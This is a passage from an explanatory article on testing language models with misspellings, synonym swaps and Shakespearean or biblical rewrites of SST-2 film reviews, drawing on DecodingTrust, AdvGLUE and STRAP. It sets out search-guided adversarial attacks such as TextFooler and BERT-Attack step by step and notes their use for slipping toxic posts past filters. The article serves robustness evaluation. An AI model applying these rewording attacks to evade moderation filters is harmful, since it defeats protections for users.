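# Word substitution and style rewriting as out-of-distribution tests of language models

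## What these tests ask and the terms they use

Word substitution and style rewriting test whether a language model depends on familiar wording. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. People use these models to answer questions and label documents. Testers take questions with known answers, reword them in ways that should not change the answers, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions.

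Film reviews give a convenient example. One critic wrote that a film's emotions "are raw and will strike a nerve", and then named the people who would feel it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, a broad study of how far users can trust OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, printed that sentence alongside three imitations of Shakespeare. The people at the end of the sentence change as follows:

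| Version | Whose nerve the film strikes |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "anyone who 's ever had family trauma" |
| Single words replaced | "anyone who is't 's ev'r hadst family trauma" |
| Whole sentence rewritten, cautiously | "any man that ever hath been afeard of his own family" |
| Whole sentence rewritten, more freely | "any whose family's ever been maimed" |

Each time, the model must decide whether the sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion of the film. If it labels the original correctly and a rewritten version wrongly, the new wording caused the error, provided that the correct answer is still the same. Testers have to check that it is, because rewording can change a sentence's meaning. In the bottom row, for example, "trauma" and "maiming" mean different things, even if the critic's approval comes through in both versions.

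The base set consists of the unaltered sentences, and each sentence's gold label is its answer on record. The second row of the table shows a word-level substitution, which keeps the sentence structure. The two rows below it show sentence-level style transformations, which change both words and syntax. The rewriter is the program that produces the altered text, and it is usually a different model from the one being tested.

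### What has to change and what has to stay

A distribution over texts is a function that gives every possible text a probability. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines a distribution more generally, as a function describing how likely each outcome of a random variable is. Nobody can write this function down for English, but we can tell that in the distribution of film reviews on the web, "a gripping thriller" is fairly likely and "the emotions art raw" is close to impossible. A model's training text is a sample from such a distribution. Test text that resembles the training text is in-distribution, and text that differs markedly from it is out-of-distribution (OOD).

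Whether a text is OOD depends on the model. Shakespearean verse is OOD for a model trained only on film reviews, but ordinary for one trained on plays. The term is also loose, because the standard definition counts any difference between two distributions. Farquhar and Gal criticise this definition in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, because people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it on only one kind. They separate four kinds, and style tests fit best under the one they call transformed distributions.

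For a test with known answers, the distribution has to cover the answers as well. Write x for a text and y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair then splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the text, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given that text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred ways to test whether language systems work on new data, sorts shifts by which of these probabilities changes. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the texts look different but the task is the same. In the opposite case, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, so the same text can have a different answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is negative in a review of software and positive in a review of mascara.

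The review calls that opposite case "label shift." The term can confuse readers comparing papers, because *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in p(y), the overall mix of answers, while the texts that go with each answer stay the same.

A style test needs covariate shift alone, so the rewriting must not change a sentence's correct label. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 base sentences correctly, and the rewriter accidentally turns five of those 90 from praise into blame. If the model correctly answers "negative" on those five and its other answers stay the same, its score against the old gold labels falls from 90 to 85 although it has made no new mistakes. These five are damaged items, meaning items whose gold label no longer holds or can no longer be determined.

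The error in this example is in the test set, where the tester has kept the old label for a changed text. Readers still label film reviews by the same rule, under which a sentence that now expresses blame is negative. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, warn that automatic methods of generating test text can produce labels that disagree with what human readers perceive, and that the covariate-shift assumption then fails unnoticed. They add that p(y), the proportion of each label, should stay fixed too. Rewriting a base set one sentence at a time keeps it fixed, but discarding damaged items afterwards may change it. If the rewriter spoils praise more often than blame, the remaining set contains too much blame, and a model that leans towards "negative" scores higher than it should.

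Changes in meaning are still hard to separate from changes in style. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of fact-checking models, ends by calling for a better separation of the two.

### Style and content

These tests assume that a text's style can change while its content stays the same. The rewriter behind the sentence-level examples above comes from Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. They loosely define style as common patterns of word choice and sentence construction, distinct from what the sentence conveys. By that definition, a change of style must produce a paraphrase. They distinguish this from attribute transfer, which changes a property such as sentiment and therefore changes the meaning. Researchers had been confusing the two. When Krishna and colleagues had people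 judge the output of two leading systems for making text more or less formal, fewer than a quarter of the sentences passed as paraphrases of their inputs.

Some linguists reject the distinction between style and meaning. In a footnote, Krishna and colleagues cite Eckert (2008), who holds that the two are inseparable, and Meyerhoff (2015), who defines style as the way one speaker varies between social settings. The objection has some force for film reviews. "Doth" sounds mock-solemn in a favorable review of a modern film, so a reader may reasonably doubt the praise. Krishna and colleagues reply that useful applications, such as simplifying a text or disguising its author, depend on treating style and meaning as separate. This is a good reason to want the distinction, but it does not show that the distinction holds.

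A tester can rely on a weaker claim. Li and colleagues call a feature s of a text task-irrelevant when knowing the correct answer y does not change the probability that the feature is present, or P(s|y) = P(s). Writing style can meet this condition for one question and fail it for another. The freest Shakespearean version above has lost the critic's point about trauma, so it would be useless for a question about what the film deals with, but it may still work for a question about whether the critic liked it. The condition can also fail within a single task. If a rewriter imitated tweets by adding hearts only to favourable reviews, the model could use the hearts to identify those reviews. Eckert's objection therefore does not rule these tests out, but a tester has to defend the separation for each style and each question.

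### Why testers manufacture the text

Earlier researchers mostly compared datasets that already differed. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, which contains short sentences from professional film reviews, and tested them on IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. Then they did the reverse. They also trained the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using transcribed telephone calls. It scored 81.4% on more telephone text, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. A change of genre therefore does not always lower the score.

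*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach to eight tasks, pairing SST-2 with reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Scores fell by about 20% on average. The best model scored 74.6% on the new datasets, but people scored only 80.1%, so part of the shortfall probably came from items that were hard or ambiguous for anyone. The weakness of natural shift is that several things change at once. Moving from SST-2 to IMDb changes the style, the length, the writers and the choice of films, and any of these could lower the score.

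Researchers making natural comparisons knew what the final round of training contained, because they had trained the classifiers on a named dataset. Outsiders have no such dataset to compare against when a model has learned from the web and people only prompt it. Wang and colleagues say they made their own test text because they could not inspect the training data, and so could not tell which existing datasets would be new in style to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Developers have since become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers reveal, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the areas where companies disclose least.

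Testers who create their own text still don't know what the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues treat tweets as only mildly OOD, because the internet is full of them, and treat Shakespearean, biblical and romantic-poetic English as more strongly OOD, because the sources are few and far from modern usage. This ranking is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data, and Shakespeare and the Bible are all over the web. A web-trained model has probably seen far fewer opinions of modern films written in the language of the Bible. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for tests like these, where the tester assumes that the test data differ from the training data without verifying it.

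Others who reuse the text tend to state the assumption more firmly. Wang and colleagues wrote that their styles "may fall outside" the training distribution. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests that includes their sentences, drops the "may" and describes the rewritten styles as falling outside that distribution. A later paper on the suite, *aiXamine* (2026), still uses these sentences as its measure of OOD robustness.

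The one clean way to ensure that a test input is OOD is to control the training data, and it works only for small models. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no misspellings. A misspelled word is therefore OOD for that model by construction. For commercial models, testers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how badly a language model predicts the altered text.

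Uncertainty about the training data weakens a good result more than a bad one. If accuracy stays high on film reviews rewritten in biblical style, the model may cope well with unfamiliar wording, or biblical wording may already have been familiar to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. If accuracy falls and the gold labels are still correct, the change in wording mattered, whatever the model was trained on, though unfamiliar style is only one possible reason.

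Manufacturing the test sentences gives the tester control, because each altered sentence can be compared directly with a partner in the base set about the same film, with the same opinion and gold label. The method also works for styles that have no labelled dataset. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), language models rewrite existing test questions in the style of invented people, under instructions to keep all the information and add none. The drawback of manufacturing is that the test depends on the rewriter, which may damage items or leave traces of its own style in the text.

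### Fixed and search-guided alteration

Testers manufacture text in two ways, and the scores from the two are not comparable. In fixed alteration, the tester applies a rule or a rewriter that does not depend on the model under test. For example, a rule might replace every "do" with "doth". Every model gets the same altered set, so accuracy on that set can be compared with accuracy on the base set.

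In search-guided alteration, a program keeps trying changes until the model fails. TextFooler, a widely used example, ranks the words of a sentence by importance and replaces the important ones with near-synonyms. Li and colleagues describe the usual way of ranking. Remove one word, see how far the model's probability for the correct answer falls, and take the size of the fall as that word's importance:

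importance of word w = Pr(correct answer | sentence) − Pr(correct answer | sentence without w)

Accuracy on the resulting sentences means little for the model that the search attacked, because the search chose them for making that model fail. Testers instead report the share of sentences for which the search succeeded and the number of attempts it needed. These figures show whether a damaging rewording exists and how hard it is to find. A fixed test estimates how often the model makes mistakes on text in a given style, which is more useful to someone deploying it for users who happen to write that way. Search-guided results matter more when someone is trying to make the model fail, for example to get a toxic post past a filter.

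Sentences that a search found by attacking one model become a fixed test set when a tester runs them on another model, and accuracy is then a sensible score. But the set is still a selection of hard cases, so it doesn't represent ordinary misspellings or synonyms.

### SST-2 as a base set

The opening example comes from the development set of SST-2, which researchers use to check models while building them. It has 872 sentences, each labeled positive or negative, so each sentence accounts for a little over a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The sentences are short and have only two possible labels, which makes them easy to rewrite and score, but a rewrite can also lose much of a sentence's content without changing its label. The sentences have been public since 2013, so a model trained on web text may have seen them with their labels. If so, some of its accuracy on the base set comes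 from memorization, and rewording could lower the score just because the new wording no longer matches the memorized text.

Wang and colleagues altered these 872 sentences by word-level substitution and by sentence-level style transformation, and gave every version to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the two methods can be compared on the same sentences.

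## Replacing words

Wang and colleagues made two word-level versions of the SST-2 sentences, one with misspelled words and stray spaces and the other with Shakespearean words in place of modern ones. Other testers take replacements from a thesaurus, word vectors, or a language model that fills in blanks. Each source produces different kinds of errors, but the procedure is much the same for all of them.

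### The procedure

A tester first decides which words may change. Function words such as "the" and "of" have few substitutes, and names have none. Negations should stay, because losing a "not" can reverse the gold label. In film reviews, the tester must also decide whether to replace words that express the opinion, such as "refreshingly". Replacing "refreshingly" tests whether a model recognizes praise in unfamiliar words, but may weaken the praise. Keeping such words protects the gold label but makes the test easier, since a model can answer from those words alone.

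The next step is to set a replacement rate. The program usually decides about each word separately, so at a rate of 0.2 each eligible word has a one in five chance of being changed. For n eligible words and a rate p, the expected number of changes is np, and the probability that the sentence stays unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.2, a sentence with 19 eligible words gets 3.8 changes on average and has about a 1% chance of staying unchanged, compared with 33% for a sentence with five. A set of short sentences can therefore contain many exact copies of the originals, which bring the measured drop in accuracy closer to zero.

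Some researchers report the share of test sentences that were actually changed. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected 117 programs for altering text and reported this share alongside the loss of accuracy. They tested 30 vocabulary-altering programs on a sample of SST-2, using a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. On average, the programs changed 67% of the sentences and lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. The classifier gives the same answer when a sentence is unchanged, so the whole loss came from the changed two-thirds, on which accuracy fell by about 8.7 points.

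The program then generates candidates for each chosen word and filters them. For example, it reduces "touches" in "a few fanciful touches" to its dictionary form, "touch", and tags it as a noun. WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, lists the verb "disturb" and the nouns "hint", "trace" and "ghost" (as in "a ghost of a smile"). A part-of-speech filter removes "disturb", and an inflection step makes the nouns plural. "Hints", "traces" and "ghosts" are all grammatical, but "a few fanciful ghosts" suggests that the film has ghosts in it. Grammar filters do not catch a wrong sense, so somebody still has to check the meaning.

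Finally, the program puts the surviving candidate into the sentence. It should also save every replacement and the random seed, so that others can rebuild the set and see which words changed.

### Misspellings and stray spaces

Wang and colleagues used the settings of HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, for their noise version, but raised the misspelling rate to 0.2. Dhole and colleagues' collection includes several programs that add similar noise. One replaces words with common misspellings, also at a default rate of 0.2. Another picks letters at random and replaces them with neighbours on the keyboard, so that "coffee" can become "coffwe". A third adds and removes spaces.

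In *aiXamine*, the test suite that reuses Wang and colleagues' sentences, the sample sentence is a 19-word review that begins "although laced with humor". It calls the film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". These are all the words that differ in either word-level version:

| Original | Noise version | Word-list version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| although | althou | although |
| laced | laced | lac'd |
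| humor | humor | hum'r |
| fanciful | fenciful | fanciful |
| refreshingly | refreshinly | refreshingly |
| serious | serius | serious |
| look | look | behold |
| young | yung | young |
| women | women | distaff |

The noise version has five misspelled words, against the 3.8 expected at a rate of 0.2. This is not unusual, since five or more words will change about a third of the time if all 19 are eligible. The true expectation is probably below 3.8, because a program that works from a list of common errors can only misspell words on the list, and a word like "a" is unlikely to be on it. Counting the changes in the finished text is better than quoting the rate setting.

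The noise version also has spaces before the comma and the final period. These may not be noise, because SST-2's ordinary text puts spaces before punctuation and inside contractions, as in "who 's". Counting every odd space as an alteration would therefore overstate the change.

One problem with random keyboard slips is that they sometimes produce another real word. "A good film" can become "a food film", and "fun" can become "gun". Lists of common errors are more realistic because they record mistakes people make. Too many errors of either kind make a sentence hard for anyone to read. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes a review in which "leaps of faith" has become "lezps of fith". A wrong answer on a sentence like that is weak evidence of how a model copes with ordinary typing.

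Automatic filters are a poor remedy here. A common one discards sentences to which a language model assigns low probability, and these include deliberately misspelled sentences. Chen and colleagues point out that such a filter may discard a review containing "chancs" and "takke", although real users type like that and the meaning is intact.

### Word lists

A word list pairs each modern word with a fixed replacement. It changed four words in the sample sentence. Two of the changes, "lac'd" and "hum'r", are only respellings, and the other two are mistakes. The list replaced "look", which is a noun in this sentence, with the verb "behold". It also produced "young distaff", which is not an old way of referring to young women. A distaff is a staff for spinning thread and, by extension, the female side of a family.

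The list version of the review about family trauma has similar faults. It contains "the emotions art raw" and "hadst", although "art" and "hadst" go with "thou". A check on part of speech and verb agreement would have caught "behold", "art" and "hadst", but not "distaff", because it is a noun. The input is therefore broken English with archaic words in it. If the model does badly, the cause may be the grammar rather than the Shakespearean vocabulary.

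Substitution lists usually have no replacement rate, so every listed word changes wherever it occurs, and a sentence without any listed words stays the same. In the sample sentence, the list left "refreshingly serious" unchanged, so a model could classify the review from those two words. The noise version misspells both. A difference in accuracy between the two versions could therefore reflect which words changed as well as how they changed.

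Lists have the advantage that a tester can check each entry once and then reuse the list on any text. Dhole and colleagues include lists for slang, abbreviations and the differences between British and American spelling in their collection. But even a correct entry can be wrong in context. They note that "MH" may stand for the Indian state of Maharashtra or for County Meath in Ireland.

### Thesauruses, word vectors and blank-filling models

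A thesaurus offers more variety than a fixed list, but its typical error is to give a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as with "ghosts". Near-synonyms also differ in tone. Chen and colleagues illustrate synonym replacement with a "sweet and playful romantic comedy" that becomes "sweet and naughty", which might suit a different audience. WordNet records opposites separately from synonyms, so a tester can easily leave opposites out.

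Word vectors make this harder. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A program can find candidate replacements for a word by comparing its vector with those of all the other words in the vocabulary and choosing the nearest. But these vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. People write "a good film" and "a bad film", "I loved it" and "I hated it", so "good" and "bad" end up close together. Raising the similarity threshold may not help, because an opposite can be closer than a synonym. Adjusting the vectors with a thesaurus can move opposites apart, and TextFooler uses vectors adjusted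 in this way. Pairs such as "French" and "German", which are neither synonyms nor opposites, remain close because they appear in similar contexts.

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by filling in blanks. The tester hides a word and takes the model's most probable fillers as candidates. These suit the whole sentence, which neighbours in a vector space often do not, and the result usually reads well. However, a word can fit the blank and still change the meaning. Both "love" and "hate" fit in "I ___ the way that it took chances", and Chen and colleagues found one replaced by the other in the output of BERT-Attack, a search program that gets its candidates from BERT.

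Dhole and colleagues include a blank-filling program meant to change what a sentence means while keeping it fluent, which they compare to the game of Telephone. The program replaces nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives to reduce grammatical mistakes. They say that two popular libraries, nlpaug and TextAttack, make many more such mistakes because neither lets users control which types of word change.

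*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on LEXam, a set of legal questions in several languages, after using nlpaug to replace some words with ones chosen by BERT. In a legal question, "buyer" and "seller" often fit the same blank, and swapping them can change the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did relatively well, especially on multiple-choice questions, and both models held up fairly well on open questions in English. These good results are easier to interpret than any losses, which could come from questions that the replacements damaged. The study calls its method an attack, but BERT chose the words without feedback from Gemini, so the changes were fixed rather than adapted to the models.

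### What changes for the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelled word splits into several. For example, "serious" may be one token, while "serius" may become two or three fragments that rarely appear in that order in the model's training data. Replacing a word with a common synonym tends to cause less of this fragmentation, though the synonym may still split differently from the original word.

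If "serius" takes two more tokens than "serious", each later word in the sentence also moves two positions along. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares GPT-2's internal activity on clean and altered text. For typos, word changes and synonyms, its measurements combine altered representations, new token boundaries and shifted positions. A large internal difference after a typo therefore doesn't prove that the model has misunderstood the word.

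Replacing words leaves the word order and most of the syntax unchanged. A reader can still see that somebody took a serious look at young women, because "yung" stands where an adjective should, and a model can use the same clues. Word-level tests therefore show whether a model can cope with strange words in a familiar arrangement, which is only part of what people mean by style.

### Searching for a damaging replacement

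The methods so far make fixed alterations. For search-guided ones, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, established the usual form of the algorithm:

1. Record the model's probability for the correct answer on the original sentence.
2. Delete or mask each word in turn to measure its importance, and rank the words.
3. Take the highest-ranked word and generate candidates for it. TextFooler uses word vectors, and BERT-Attack uses a masked language model.
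4. Try each candidate in the sentence. If one flips the prediction, stop.
5. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability most, and go on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives the sample review a 0.96 probability of being positive. Deleting "refreshingly" lowers this to 0.70, deleting "serious" lowers it to 0.85, and every other deletion lowers it less. The program starts by replacing "refreshingly" with "surprisingly", which lowers the probability to 0.72. It then replaces "serious" with "grave", which lowers it to 0.46. The prediction is now negative, so the search ends with "a surprisingly grave look at young women".

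A positive review may still be positive after an attack replaces some of its words, but less clearly so. The attack searches for any replacement that shifts the model's prediction, and making the review less positive is an easy way to do that. It therefore tends to select the bad candidates from its source of replacements, such as antonyms, which often have similar word vectors. Damaged items are a bigger problem here than in fixed tests. In a study of three such attacks by Chen and colleagues, people judged fewer than a third of the output sentences valid.

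The search also takes many queries. With 50 candidates per word, the example needs one query for the original, 19 for the deletions and up to 100 for the two replacements. Working through all 19 words could take 970 queries, whereas a fixed alteration takes one. Because the program keeps its best choice at each word, it can miss a combination that would have worked, so a failed search does not prove that the model is safe from rewording.

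Most of these programs need the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. Some also use gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's output, but computing them requires access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues found no advantage in using gradients to rank the words.

*How Perturbations Propagate* compares text altered by a gradient-guided search with a control copy that has random tokens in the same positions. The changes are in the same places, so a difference between the two copies comes from the choice of token. A tester using TextFooler, for example, could make a similar control with randomly chosen synonyms to measure how much the search adds to the effect of replacing those words.

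### AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++

AdvGLUE (2021) is a collection of altered items from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes SST-2. It uses 14 methods to make models similar to BERT fail, and people checked the results. Only five of the methods replace words, while five alter whole sentences and four rely on text written by people.

For AdvGLUE++, Wang and colleagues used the five word-level methods to attack three newer open models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Two of the methods are TextFooler and BERT-Attack. A third, TextBugger, misspells important words. SememePSO takes substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and searches for the best combination. SemAttack uses gradients to choose among candidates that lie close together in the model's own representation of words. Wang and colleagues then gave the resulting sentences to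 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

GPT-4 averaged 78.18% on AdvGLUE and 55.64% on the part of AdvGLUE++ made against Alpaca. By task, its accuracy was as follows:

| Task | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this film review positive or negative? (SST-2) | 69.92% | 77.17% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 92.18% | 23.14% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, matched) | 69.97% | 65.74% |
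| The same, with other kinds of text (MNLI, mismatched) | 68.03% | 61.71% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 80.16% | 57.51% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 88.81% | 48.58% |

On film reviews, GPT-4 did better on AdvGLUE++, the supposedly harder set. Much of the fall in the average comes from the question pairs. Without them, the averages are 75.4% and 62.1%, and the gap shrinks from 22.5 points to 13.2.

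GPT-4's 23% accuracy on question pairs is suspicious. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give about 50%, so GPT-4 was systematically disagreeing with the gold labels. It may share a weakness with Alpaca, but some of the labels may also be wrong. Replacing one word in one of two matching questions can easily give them different meanings, and then "no" is the right answer. Wang and colleagues mention human checking for AdvGLUE but describe none for AdvGLUE++.

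The choice of target model for the search also affects which attack looks most dangerous to GPT-4. On SST-2, TextBugger's misspellings fooled GPT-4 in 9% of cases when the search had targeted Alpaca and in 44% when it had targeted StableVicuna. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 19% to 7% with the same change of target. Results from a single target model could therefore suggest that typos are harmless to GPT-4 or that they are its main weakness, depending on the model chosen.

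Wang and colleagues warned GPT-4 that an adversary might have added typos or replaced words with synonyms. This made little difference to its AdvGLUE average, which was 78.41% with the warning, but its accuracy on film reviews rose from 69.92% to 75.07%.

### Why these scores are not comparable with fixed tests

Comparing 55.64% with a score on misspelled or Shakespearean reviews doesn't show that synonyms are far more harmful, mainly because the synonym test includes only sentences for which a search found a damaging version. If a search finds damaging versions of 40 out of 100 sentences, and a second model answers 22 of those 40 correctly, that model scores 55%. The same model might score 90% on all 100 sentences with randomly chosen synonyms.

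Testing a model on more altered versions of an item also makes at least one error more likely, even without a search for versions that fool it. Chen and colleagues made at least 100 altered versions of each test item and tested a RoBERTa model that was right on 95.3% of the unaltered items. At the lightest level of rule-based alteration, which used no information from the model, it was right on 90.1% of the versions. In the same set of answers, it was right on *every* version for only 35.5% of the items. With 100 independent tries, a 1% chance of error per try would produce at least one error on 63% of items.

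The baseline is also a problem. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 lost 31.97 points on the Alpaca sentences, 28.61 on the Vicuna sentences and 24.26 on the StableVicuna sentences. Adding each loss to GPT-4's score on the same sentences gives about 87.6% every time, which is also its accuracy on the unaltered items behind AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues appear to have used one baseline for all four sets, although the sets contain different selections of sentences. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models, defines the loss better, by subtracting the result on each altered sentence from the result on its original.

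### Later models

The GPT-4 scores are for a version from March 2023. *aiXamine* ran AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ on models available in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest overall score in the suite but did poorly on altered items from MNLI. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters beat the 7-billion version on most measures but was markedly weak on the adversarial ones. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, also lost a good deal of adversarial robustness, especially the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A better or larger model is therefore not always harder to fool with altered text. The summary in *aiXamine* mislabels AdvGLUE as "jailbreak prompts", since the items are ordinary reviews, questions and sentence pairs with changed wording.

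These old collections may be unreliable tests of the models of late 2026. AdvGLUE has been public for five years, so newer models may have memorized its answers. The AdvGLUE++ searches targeted models that are now weak, such as Alpaca, and the sentences that fooled them may not fool a much stronger model. That model could still be easy to fool with other sentences. To find out, a tester has to run a new search against the current model, or against a recent open model whose probabilities are available, and have people check the sentences before scoring anything.

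## Rewriting whole sentences in another style

Changing the syntax as well as the words requires a rewriter that handles a whole sentence at once. The obvious training data for one is pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles, but such pairs are rare. Modernized versions of Shakespeare's plays provide them for one style, while there is no collection of film reviews in both ordinary and biblical English.

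Krishna and colleagues developed STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), which trains without ready-made pairs and needs only a collection of text in the target style. Wang and colleagues used it for their sentence-level versions of the film reviews, so their results depend on how STRAP rewrites sentences.

### How STRAP works

Removing a style is easier than adding one, because a plain paraphrase of almost any sentence loses some of its mannerisms. STRAP creates the missing pairs by removing the style from real examples. For biblical English, the steps are:

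1. A paraphraser, f_para, turns each Bible sentence x into a plainer sentence, z = f_para(x).
2. A second model, the inverse paraphraser f_inv, trains on these pairs to recover x from z. The training penalizes it for every word of x to which it gave a low probability.
3. To rewrite a new sentence s, the tester runs it through both models: s′ = f_inv(f_para(s)).

The inverse paraphraser learns to write from the real biblical sentence in each training pair. A film review also goes through the paraphraser first, so the inverse paraphraser receives the kind of plain text it was trained on.

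Both models are fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. Each style has its own inverse paraphraser, trained on about 25,000 sentences for Shakespeare, 27,000 for Romantic poetry, 31,000 for the Bible and over five million for tweets.

The paraphraser needs pairs too, but only pairs of ordinary paraphrases, and these are plentiful. Krishna and colleagues started from ParaNMT-50M, in which each English sentence has a partner that a machine translated from the Czech version of the same sentence. They then discarded nearly all of it:

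| Filter | Pairs left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.41 million |
| The two sentences mean nearly the same | 30.49 million |
| They share few three-word sequences | 9.03 million |
| They share at most half their words | 1.96 million |
| The shared words come in a different order | 112,010 |
| The lengths are similar and moderate | 82,640 |
| The text is English | 74,550 |

The word-order filter is the strictest and removes 94% of the sentence pairs that reach it. It keeps a sentence pair only if at least half of all pairs of shared words appear in the opposite order in the two sentences. The cut-off for similarity of meaning is 0.7 in the main text but 0.5 in the appendix, so it is worth checking the released code before retraining the paraphraser.

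The filters are this strict because a paraphraser that mostly copies its input leaves the style in place. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to tell eleven styles apart, including Shakespeare, tweets, song lyrics and the novels of James Joyce. It correctly identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of their paraphrases. When the paraphraser was trained without the filters for different words and word order, the classifier's accuracy on the paraphrases was 51.5%.

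The classifier's 42.5% accuracy is still far above the 9% expected from random guessing, and it rose to 65.8% when Krishna and colleagues retrained the classifier on paraphrased text. The paraphraser clearly doesn't produce neutral English, although some of this accuracy may come from subject matter, since a paraphrase of a verse about the sabbath still mentions the sabbath.

The paraphrasing step still helps when rewriting new text. On the Shakespeare data, a classifier assigned 71.7% of STRAP's outputs to the intended style. When Krishna and colleagues gave the original sentences directly to the inverse paraphraser, the share fell to 40.1%. These outputs stayed closer in meaning to their inputs, largely because less had changed.

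### Trading meaning for style

The main setting a tester can adjust is p, which controls how many words the inverse paraphraser chooses from. The paraphraser writes one word at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability, then draws from the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the four most likely words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. At p = 0, called greedy decoding, it always takes the top word. At p = 0.6 it draws from the top two, and at p = 0.9 from the top three. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the cautious Shakespearean version of the family-trauma review and a higher p for the freer one.

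On the Shakespeare data, people judged 79.3% of the greedy outputs to be paraphrases of their inputs, but only 54.0% of the outputs at p = 0.9. Style accuracy, the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style, rose from 70.7% to 74.7%. Each figure comes from 150 sentences, so sampling at p = 0.9 produced six more sentences in the right style but 38 fewer paraphrases. The raters agreed only slightly to moderately and seemed to find Shakespeare harder to judge than modern English, but the loss of paraphrases is much too large to be noise.

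That sounds like a decisive case for greedy decoding, but the classifier there had only two styles to choose from. With eleven, the gain in style is larger. These are the results for the four styles that Wang and colleagues later used, with similarity of meaning scored automatically out of 100:

| Target style | Style accuracy at p = 0 / 0.6 / 0.9 | Similarity at p = 0 / 0.6 / 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
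| Tweets | 20.0% / 28.9% / 40.8% | 71.0 / 67.5 / 60.0 |
| Shakespeare | 36.8% / 52.1% / 63.7% | 65.5 / 58.6 / 48.9 |
| Bible | 48.0% / 52.5% / 56.9% | 58.4 / 55.1 / 49.4 |
| Romantic poetry | 55.0% / 62.4% / 69.8% | 63.8 / 60.3 / 55.3 |

The classifier recognized barely a third of the "Shakespearean" sentences produced by greedy decoding as Shakespeare. Some of the rest may be near misses, since the classifier tended to confuse Shakespeare with Joyce. But a test set labeled "Shakespeare, p = 0" probably contains many sentences that don't resemble Shakespeare's style much, which makes it an easier test than the label suggests. The problem is worse for tweets. The inputs here came from the other ten styles, so the percentages may differ for film reviews.

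Higher p also produces more broken sentences. Krishna and colleagues measured fluency with a classifier trained on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It classified 76.9% of the greedy Shakespearean outputs as acceptable, and 44.2% of those at p = 0.9. Shakespeare's own sentences scored only 59.9%, because the classifier was trained on modern English. By this measure, the greedy outputs are more conventional than Shakespeare's writing, while the outputs at p = 0.9 are less fluent.

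### A joint score, and how to game the alternative

A good rewriter has to get the style, the meaning and the grammar right in the same sentence. Krishna and colleagues combine the three in a joint score:

J = (1/|X|) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

The sum runs over all sentences x in the test set X, which contains |X| sentences. ACC(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns the output to the target style and 0 otherwise. FL(x) is 1 if the output passes as fluent and 0 otherwise. SIM(x) is the similarity of meaning, on a scale up to 1. An output in the wrong style therefore scores zero, even if it keeps the meaning perfectly.

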